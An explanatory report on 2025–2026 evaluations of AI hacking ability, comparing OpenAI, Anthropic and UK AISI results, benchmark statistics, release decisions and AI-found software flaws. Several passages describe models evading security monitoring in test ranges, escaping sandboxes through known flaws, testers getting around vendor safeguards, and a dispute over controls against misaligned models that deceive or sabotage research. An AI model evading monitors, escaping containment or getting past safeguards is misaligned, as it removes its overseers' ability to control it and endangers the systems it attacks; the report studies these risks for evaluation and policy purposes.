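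The cyber range showed a much clearer improvement, from 8 of 15 scenarios passed to 12. However, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model with a 5% success rate would still have about a 56% chance of passing (1 − 0.95¹⁶). The range therefore doesn't show how reliably a model succeeds. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed the scenario that most directly tested whether it could avoid security monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges that the range does not yet represent a hardened target, which helps explain why it could say only that it couldn't rule out High.

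Irregular's results for the same period give a different picture of when the models improved:

| Model | OpenAI's range | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion | Long scenarios solved | Treated as High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 of 15 | 37% | 41% | 43% | No figure | No |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 of 11 | 100% | 80% | 53% | 1 | No |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 of 15 | 68% | 75% | 52% | No figure | No |
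| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 of 15 | 86% | 72% | 53% | 0 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11 of 15 | 88% | 73% | 48% | 5 of 11 | Yes |

The second column comes from OpenAI and the next four from Irregular. OpenAI's 47% range score for GPT-5.2 Thinking counts four scenarios without a result as failures. Irregular's figures aren't strictly comparable either, because it used different software to run some of the models and may have changed the selection of challenges.

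On Irregular's single-skill challenges, the big improvement came with GPT-5.2 in December, and GPT-5.3-Codex was no better than GPT-5.2 Thinking in any category. But GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's long scenarios, which require planning a multi-stage attack and recovering when something goes wrong. OpenAI's next model, in March, was the first to solve several. OpenAI's first High rating, in February, was therefore about two months late if judged by single skills, but a month early if judged by whole attacks. A precautionary rating should come before the capability is proven, so February seems reasonable.

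Two government institutes also had early access. CAISI, the US institute, used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new bugs in real software and saw it still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. This supports Matin's point about long working times, although OpenAI's summary of CAISI's work contains no scores. AISI tested both the model and its safeguards, and found a way past the safeguards in about ten hours.

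OpenAI released the model anyway, judging that several layers of protection together made the risk low enough. Logged-in users could use its hacking abilities by default, but those who frequently did high-risk work had to verify their identity. OpenAI also monitored conversations automatically and could suspend accounts.

### How the rating passed to later models

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber ability, according to the *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI rated it High as a precaution because it met all the canary thresholds, the same reason it gave for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model specialised for coding.

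GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on both CVE-Bench and the range, but much better on Irregular's long scenarios. It solved 5 of the 11 at least once, but its average success rate was only 11%, so it usually failed even at those five. Judging by OpenAI's tests alone, the model would have seemed slightly worse at hacking than GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April with what it described as its strongest safeguards to date. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, six months after it first said the same about High ability.

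### AISI's time horizon

AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute builds the measure for hacking:

1. AISI collects self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness, and gives each one a human completion time. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
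2. It runs each model on the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.
3. From the model's successes and failures, it estimates the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time.
4. It fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date, which gives a doubling time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

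In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. If the horizon doubles every d months, the growth over a year is:

yearly growth = 2^(12/d)

A time horizon that doubles every 8 months grows about 2.8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 5.9-fold. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes on the slower trend and 94 minutes on the faster one. Anyone who planned by the November figure of 8 months would have expected less than half as much progress as the faster trend implies.

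The faster trend doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold growth per year. METR's independent data on software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

The measure is less reliable for long tasks because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on them. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came after the February estimate, solved nearly all of these long tasks and were well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

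The token limit keeps AISI's results comparable between models, but the results understate what the best models can do. CAISI saw GPT-5.3-Codex still finding new results after 50 million tokens, twenty times AISI's limit. AISI's trend may therefore miss some of the long-running work that worried OpenAI most.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI published its Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025, the same day as GPT-5.2-Codex came out and eight days after OpenAI's warning. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as a summary of two years of testing, meant to inform policy and to "cut through hype and misinformation".

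AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete half the time had grown from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. It put the doubling time at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, so progress may have been faster. The measured task length depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, but its task length was only 16 minutes because AISI required it to succeed 80% of the time.

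Some of the change from 8 months to 4.7 may come from differences in method. The Trends Report's curve starts in 2023, when models were improving more slowly, while the February estimate starts in late 2024. The report also relied on experts' estimates of how long each task takes, whereas AISI later used measured times for many of the tasks. So the February figure may reflect better measurement of a speed-up that began a year earlier, rather than a sudden one that winter.

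The Trends Report supports one of OpenAI's reasons for rating its models below High at the time, which was that they were not reliable enough for sustained attacks. AISI found that models still struggled with its cyber range, where an attack takes many steps. They increasingly completed the first stage but rarely the second or third, which were harder. However, AISI covered only models released up to October 2025, so it could not confirm or contradict the 76% that OpenAI reported for its November model.

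### Early, on time or late?

OpenAI's warning came roughly on time, judging by AISI's independent trend. The trend can show whether OpenAI's forecast depended on unusually fast progress. However, AISI cautions that it can't predict when models will reach a particular threshold, so it can't be used to determine when they should have reached High.

OpenAI first treated a model as High 57 days after the warning. If the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, it would have grown by about a third in that time. If it was doubling every 8 months, the same growth would have taken about 97 days. The first High model might then have arrived in mid-March instead of early February, but the warning would still have been sensible.

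The warning was also ahead of the public evidence from outside the company. In December, the Trends Report gave the slower estimate, and AISI published the faster one only after testing Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had an advantage because it could test its own models before anyone else.

The warning was less useful as notice to defenders, because eight weeks is very little time for a hospital or a water company to fix old systems. Irregular's results also suggest that models with much better individual skills appeared within days of the warning. OpenAI could have warned people earlier in the autumn, when it first saw GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's results, although Irregular's flat results would have made a warning harder to justify.

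### The dispute over safeguards

Within a week of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The group said OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned models that its framework requires for models rated High (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging research.

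OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model has both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Based on its tests and its experts' assessments, OpenAI had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, so it concluded that the requirement did not apply.

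The framework gives some support to both sides. In its table of cyber thresholds, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment at High "for large-scale internal deployment". The neighbouring column, which explains the risk, includes the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI can argue that the safeguards are meant to address that risk and should apply only when it is present. But the requirement itself doesn't mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

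Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its evidence on autonomy was weak. OpenAI acknowledged it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks. In the same document, it said the model's results on the cyber range suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked this ability, especially because an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

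OpenAI assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, yet it assumed that the model fell short on long-range autonomy, which it also couldn't properly measure. The framework doesn't clearly require the same caution in both cases, because long-range autonomy is a research category without High and Critical levels. Still, the reason for giving a precautionary rating is that a company shouldn't treat a lack of good tests as a sign of safety.

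OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model and said the results suggested the model had a low tendency towards misalignment. But it checked the activity after the fact, and acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. If the requirement applied, OpenAI had probably not met it.

The Midas Project also said that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release, which seems fair, since the company had published the framework ten months earlier. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Nolan. The complaint concerned what OpenAI owed the public once it had given the High rating, and did not challenge the rating itself.

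By August 2026, an incident during OpenAI's internal testing had affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the incident had made stronger monitoring and containment more urgent. The incident involved later models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was unsafe to use inside OpenAI, but it does show why the critics cared about safeguards that customers would never see.

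## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5: similar outside scores, different company decisions

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made opposite decisions about releasing two models with similar hacking scores. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations, largely because of its hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April with a High rating. AISI tested both models and at first found little difference between them. It then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack that GPT-5.5 had failed to finish.

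### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. In the company's tests, the model found zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them with little human guidance. Anthropic reasoned that these skills could help attackers as well as defenders, so it decided to offer the model to defenders first.

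*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits. Earlier Claude models could find flaws but could rarely turn them into attacks. Mythos Preview could do this and also combine the results into a complete attack.

Anthropic's system card describes two tests of these skills on real software. The first is CyberGym, in which Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of 1,507 known flaws and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 67%. This result alone is a weak reason to withhold a model, because CyberGym doesn't require the model to find a new flaw or build a full exploit. The gap also shrank when Epoch AI used a score of 74% for Opus 4.6, following a note in a later Anthropic system card.

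The second test shows a much larger difference. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 categories of crashes caused by these flaws and asked it to build exploits that could read and copy a secret. The model made 250 attempts, five per category. Anthropic counted 181 working exploits and another 29 attempts that gained partial control. Opus 4.6 had earlier produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts.

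However, almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successful Firefox exploits used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, the model built a full exploit in 4.4% of attempts, according to *Firefox 147*, an outside summary of the charts in the system card. It still gained at least partial control in 85% of attempts, compared with 8% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also ran the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally contains an attack, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer. The test still supports Anthropic's claim that the model was far better at building exploits.

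Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to partners that maintain important software. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* puts the number of companies at roughly 50. Anthropic allowed the partners to use the model only for cybersecurity and provided up to $100 million in credits for this work. It monitored their use but did not block requests that looked risky, because many of those would have been legitimate security work.

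### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

AISI tests whole attacks on its own two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a company's network, with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts inside the network without passwords and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. AISI planted common weaknesses in both, such as outdated software and reused passwords.

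AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones". It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. The average of 22 implies that the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, so most of the lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three complete attempts.

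The model did not complete "Cooling Tower". It got stuck in the office-computing part of the range, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models usually gain more from large token budgets, so a test with a small budget can hide how much better they are. A well-funded attacker could use more tokens than AISI allowed, while one with less money might find Mythos Preview much less useful than its score of 3 out of 10 suggests.

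In May, AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint, a version of a model saved during development. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's partners had received this newer checkpoint. AISI's first results were therefore probably too low for the model that people outside Anthropic were using, though both checkpoints had the same name.

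### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in n attempts is:

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. A model with a true success rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten only about 3% of the time. A model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three times or fewer about equally rarely. Any rate between these two could easily produce 3 successes in 10. The same calculation gives the usual 95% range for each of AISI's results:

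| Successes in 10 attempts | True success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 31% |
| 1 | 0.3 to 45% |
| 2 | 3 to 56% |
| 3 | 7 to 65% |
| 6 | 26 to 88% |

The ranges for 3 and 6 successes overlap a lot. The two checkpoints combined had nine successes in twenty attempts. If they were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time, so the results from "The Last Ones" alone are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. "Cooling Tower" makes an improvement more likely, because the newer checkpoint completed it three times and the older one never did.

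AISI would need about 40 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that is up to 4 billion tokens per model. The average number of steps completed can be compared using fewer attempts, because even a failed attempt shows how far the model got.

A model's exact success rate may not matter much for its cyber rating, because one complete attack already proves the ability. The rate matters more for claims that one model is better than another.

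### GPT-5.5 catches up

AISI also has 95 shorter hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that at the expert level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

But in April, AISI had published a score of 73% for Mythos Preview, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5. AISI gave each model five attempts per task, and all these percentages are consistent with 21 expert tasks, or 105 attempts. If so, 73% is 77 successes and 68.6% is 72, a difference of only five, which a rerun or a few corrected grades could explain.

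OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives yet another score for GPT-5.5 from AISI's tests before release, 66.7% with a margin of error of ±15.9 percentage points. Either model can come first, depending on which published scores a reader compares. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also noted that the gap was within the margin of error, so the two models were effectively tied on these tasks.

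The published results for "The Last Ones" vary too. GPT-5.5 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts according to OpenAI's system card, 2 of 10 in AISI's evaluation and 3 of 10 in AISI's May update. OpenAI had given AISI two checkpoints, one of which refused fewer requests, so AISI may not have tested the same version each time. A single model could also have produced all three results by chance. GPT-5.5 completed about 22 steps on average, the same as the older Mythos checkpoint.

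At the end of April, it was reasonable to think that the two models were about equally good at hacking. AISI concluded that these skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, other developers could soon have models with similar skills, even without training them specifically to hack.

### OpenAI's reasons for choosing High

OpenAI had stronger evidence for rating GPT-5.5 High than it had for its first two High models, which it rated that way as a precaution. In a test called VulnLMP, the model searched for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including web browsers, working for days at a time. It found credible flaws and sometimes gained limited control over the program, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI counted this as evidence that the model was High but not Critical.

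In this test, GPT-5.5 was weakest at deciding which flaws were worth pursuing and at turning crashes into usable attacks. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview was especially good at both. The companies used different targets and set-ups, so their descriptions can't establish which model was better at exploitation, but they suggest a difference that AISI's scores did not show.

GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios on OpenAI's cyber range, up from 11 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, including one that required evading security monitoring, which both previous High models had failed to do. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 might remove some bottlenecks by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, which is close to OpenAI's definition of High. But Irregular still saw limits in real-world use, such as how well the model could hide what it was doing. CAISI's experts saw only a marginal improvement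 over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The formal ratings do not explain why the companies acted differently, because both companies had put models of this strength in the lower of their two cyber categories. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has two cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known kinds of attack but still depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can carry out whole operations on its own, adapt to obstacles and develop new methods of attack. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5, which was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, in Tier 1.

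Safeguards better explain the companies' different decisions. OpenAI had been releasing models it rated High with safeguards since February. Anthropic planned to block dangerous requests in future public models but was still developing the safeguards to do so. AISI's scores don't reflect this difference because AISI measures ability with refusals reduced.

It's unclear, though, whether OpenAI's safeguards were strong enough. AISI's testers found a general way around them in six hours, and a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether OpenAI's later changes blocked that method. OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.5 therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic could safely have released Mythos Preview.

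### The case that Mythos was overhyped

Sceptics pointed out that anyone could use GPT-5.5 and that it had not caused a catastrophe. If Mythos Preview was no better at hacking, withholding it seemed unnecessary. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution, or might have limited access because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers. Other critics considered the restrictions a publicity stunt.

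Some evidence also suggested that older or smaller models could already find similar flaws. The security start-up AISLE reported that even small open-weight models could recognise several vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. The maintainer of curl, whose project had already used several AI tools, got only one low-severity finding from Mythos Preview and saw no evidence that it was better than those tools.

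The security company XBOW gave a more mixed assessment. Its experts called Mythos Preview a major advance, and the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 on XBOW's benchmark. But it was expensive and weaker at some tasks requiring judgment, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run. XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results at a lower cost. An attacker with a fixed budget might therefore prefer GPT-5.5, which was already public.

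The blogger Zvi defended Anthropic's decision in *Claude Mythos*. He argued that OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless, out of a general worry about the unknown, while Anthropic knew of a specific danger. He thought releasing Mythos Preview to anyone with a credit card would give attackers exploits for "essentially all the software on Earth".

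That is much more than Anthropic's published tests could support. But the sceptics' arguments also have gaps. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and attackers may take months to make full use of a new model, so a few quiet weeks don't show that its abilities were harmless. AISLE's finding is about recognising flaws, which is easier than finding them in a large program and much easier than exploiting them, the skill that worried Anthropic most.

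### Epoch AI's review

On 11 June, Epoch AI published a review of the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had seemed no better than GPT-5.5 for two reasons. Some people had compared GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which really was about equally good. Others had relied on saturated benchmarks. The difference became clearer once researchers published harder tests of exploitation:

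| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% | AISI |
| Irregular's long scenarios | 29% | 26% | Each developer's report |
| XBOW's test of attacks on web applications | About 92% | About 88% | XBOW |
| ExploitBench | 69% | 34% | Anthropic's report |

The XBOW percentages are estimates from a chart. On ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, with several of the engine's protections switched on. It earns partial credit for each of 16 abilities it demonstrates, the last of which is running arbitrary code. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview reached that last step on 21 of the 41 flaws. The only other model to reach it did so on two flaws, using its developer's or tester's own software rather than the benchmark's standard set-up.

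ExploitGym, another new benchmark, covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. That is a roughly tenfold difference, though the two models were only 16 percentage points apart on CyberGym in Anthropic's April figures. The main ExploitGym test ran with some standard protections switched off, so these results do not show that Mythos Preview could break into 157 fully protected systems.

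Epoch AI's result is more convincing than any single benchmark, but it is uncertain. Its 90% confidence intervals overlap, at 3 to 13 months ahead of trend for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. The evidence is also not fully independent of Anthropic, which ran Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and ExploitGym itself, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results. Another large gain came from a test that Anthropic helped develop, in which models exploit programs that manage cryptocurrency.

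The ExploitBench comparison may also favour Anthropic's models. ExploitBench ran them with safeguards off, and it warned that scores on the public leaderboard may come from models with their usual safeguards on. If GPT-5.5 refused some tasks, its score of 34% would understate its ability. But refusals would not explain why Mythos Preview did so much better than Anthropic's earlier models.

Epoch AI was less certain that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. Project Glasswing had paid for extensive searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage was clearest in exploiting flaws, which also helped it raise fewer false alarms, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

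The review largely supports Anthropic's reason for caution, but most of this evidence was not available in April. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that no public exploitation benchmark had been hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. Outsiders had to either judge the decision by tests on which GPT-5.5 did equally well or trust Anthropic's account of its findings.

### How AISI's ranges differ from real networks

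AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone had already given it access. Getting that access is often difficult in a real attack. AISI also gave the model a goal and a starting point, so it did not have to choose a target.

The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked many common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. One of OpenAI's two examples of High ability is automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. GPT-5.5's success on "The Last Ones" doesn't show that it could do this, because the same caveats apply.

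Anthropic's system card includes one test with a target closer to a hardened system. An outside partner placed Mythos Preview in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program. The model was good at escaping through known flaws and configuration mistakes, but it found no new way out when the sandbox was up to date and correctly configured. The partner considered these results a lower bound on the model's ability, so a longer search might have succeeded.

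AISI later built a harder version of "The Last Ones" called "Doing Life", a small network with antivirus software on every machine. AISI also disabled some outdated network features and added protection against tampering with network traffic. By June, no model had completed all 23 steps, but at least one had reached step 21 despite these basic protections. The range recorded suspicious activity but nobody acted on it, whereas a real security team might have stopped the attack much earlier.

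### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released its next model in two forms on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 was only for vetted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing. Both forms use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. If it finds something suspicious, a separate language model helps decide whether to block the request. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, so it may still refuse.

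Anthropic's ExploitBench results show how important these safeguards are. Mythos 5 scored 78%, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview and 40% for Opus 4.8. When Anthropic ran the same tasks with Fable 5's safeguards on, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but they took an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some work by then. Outside testers got around the safeguards on some tasks, but before the release nobody had found a method that worked reliably on all of them.

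AISI tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5 and found them about as capable as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 also completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It did not complete "Cooling Tower", which Mythos Preview had completed three times. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance or to AISI having tested an unfinished version. On Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 built a full exploit in 88% of attempts, compared with 71% for Mythos Preview in a new run.

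Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on the company's internal cyber tests. It had already sold the public a model as capable as Mythos Preview, Fable 5, but if the safeguards worked as intended, people who asked Fable 5 for help with hacking got roughly the ability of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but lower on Irregular's long scenarios, where its average success rate was 17% against GPT-5.5's 26%. The companies' public products were therefore much closer in hacking ability than their decisions in April had suggested.

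## Vulnerabilities that AI has found in real software

AI systems have been finding unknown flaws in widely used software since at least late 2024. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had reported 5,087 suspected vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 629 of them. News stories quote both reported and patched totals as the number of vulnerabilities AI has "found", so it matters which one a company is using.

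### Why a maintainer's fix is good evidence

Software maintainers have little reason to favor the company whose model found a flaw in their code. If they confirm a vulnerability, they have to write a patch, publish a warning and admit that users were exposed, which gives them good reason to reject a weak report. They also know the code better than almost anyone else, and in open-source projects any programmer can inspect the fix.

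Real software, unlike a capture-the-flag puzzle, has no guaranteed flaw to find and no published answer to memorise. This is true even if the model's developer chose the target, ran the search and wrote the announcement. Although the developer can choose to publicise only its best results, it can't make someone else's code faulty.

The evidence is weaker when the finder and the maintainer are the same company, as when Google finds flaws in its Chrome browser.

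### From candidate to fix

A "vulnerability" in a company's total may have reached any of these stages:

1. **Candidate:** the model thinks it has found a flaw.
2. **Confirmed:** a person has reproduced the flaw and agrees that it is real.
3. **Rated:** someone has judged how severe it is.
4. **Exploitable:** someone has built a working exploit.
5. **Fixed:** the maintainers have released a patch.

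A fixed flaw can still hurt people who haven't installed the patch, so Google counts restarting Chrome to apply the update as the last step in a bug's life cycle.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws its models find in open-source software. The figures for 2 November 2026 cover a year of searching by Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
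|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Maintainer has replied | 3,635 | 10% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

The biggest drop comes before anyone outside Anthropic has looked at the findings. The firms rejected only 367 of the candidates they reviewed, or about 6%, so most of the others are waiting for review and may well be real. The stages also don't follow one another as neatly as the table suggests, because Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

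According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), valid findings include duplicates and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for instance because the program rarely runs the faulty code. A reply from a maintainer doesn't necessarily mean that they agree there is a problem.

The table leaves out severity, and the best figures on that are from May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be valid but only 1,094 to be as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

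Anthropic gives no total for the fourth stage, so readers can't tell how many of these flaws an attacker could actually use.

### How Anthropic's "thousands" hold up

Anthropic's early reports on Project Glasswing emphasised thousands of high-severity and critical flaws, as Garrity (2026) recalled in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By May, reviewers had confirmed just over a thousand in open-source software. Anthropic estimated nearly 3,900 by assuming that unreviewed candidates would be confirmed at the same rate as reviewed ones. That estimate may be too high if reviewers started with the most promising candidates.

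By November the outside firms had confirmed about 6,000 flaws of all severities, so "thousands" is a fair description of the confirmed flaws, but maintainers have patched only 629 so far. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, examined the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. If the maintainers' percentage applied to all 629 patched flaws, about 320 would be high or critical by their standards.

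Anthropic also said in May that its roughly 50 Glasswing partners had together found more than ten thousand high-severity or critical flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of these, as well as 1,600 less serious bugs that are not in the total. Most partners have not published counts that outsiders could add up, so Anthropic and its partners are the only source for the total.

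The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its details are published, and the project was less than seven weeks old.

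*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, by May. The share had risen to 12% by November. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding so that outsiders can check its claims later. The hash is a string of characters calculated from the finding's full details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but changing even one word of the details would produce a different hash. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can confirm that it has not rewritten them.

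Garrity found problems in this ledger after an update in late August. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The ledger also had 245 withdrawn entries, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's figure of 91.4% valid findings. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and publishes a new hash, so a withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean the finding was invalid. In November, however, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates.

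### Firefox

Mozilla's figures are more useful for judging a particular model, because Mozilla maintains the Firefox browser and reports separately what Mythos Preview found.

In February 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports over two weeks while testing Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that Mozilla had fixed more than 100 bugs that Claude found, including 22 security flaws. Fourteen of the 22 were high-severity, according to *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

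Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reported a much larger second round. Mythos Preview found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In all, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Of the remaining 152, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 itself, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore found roughly 310 of the 423, or nearly three quarters.

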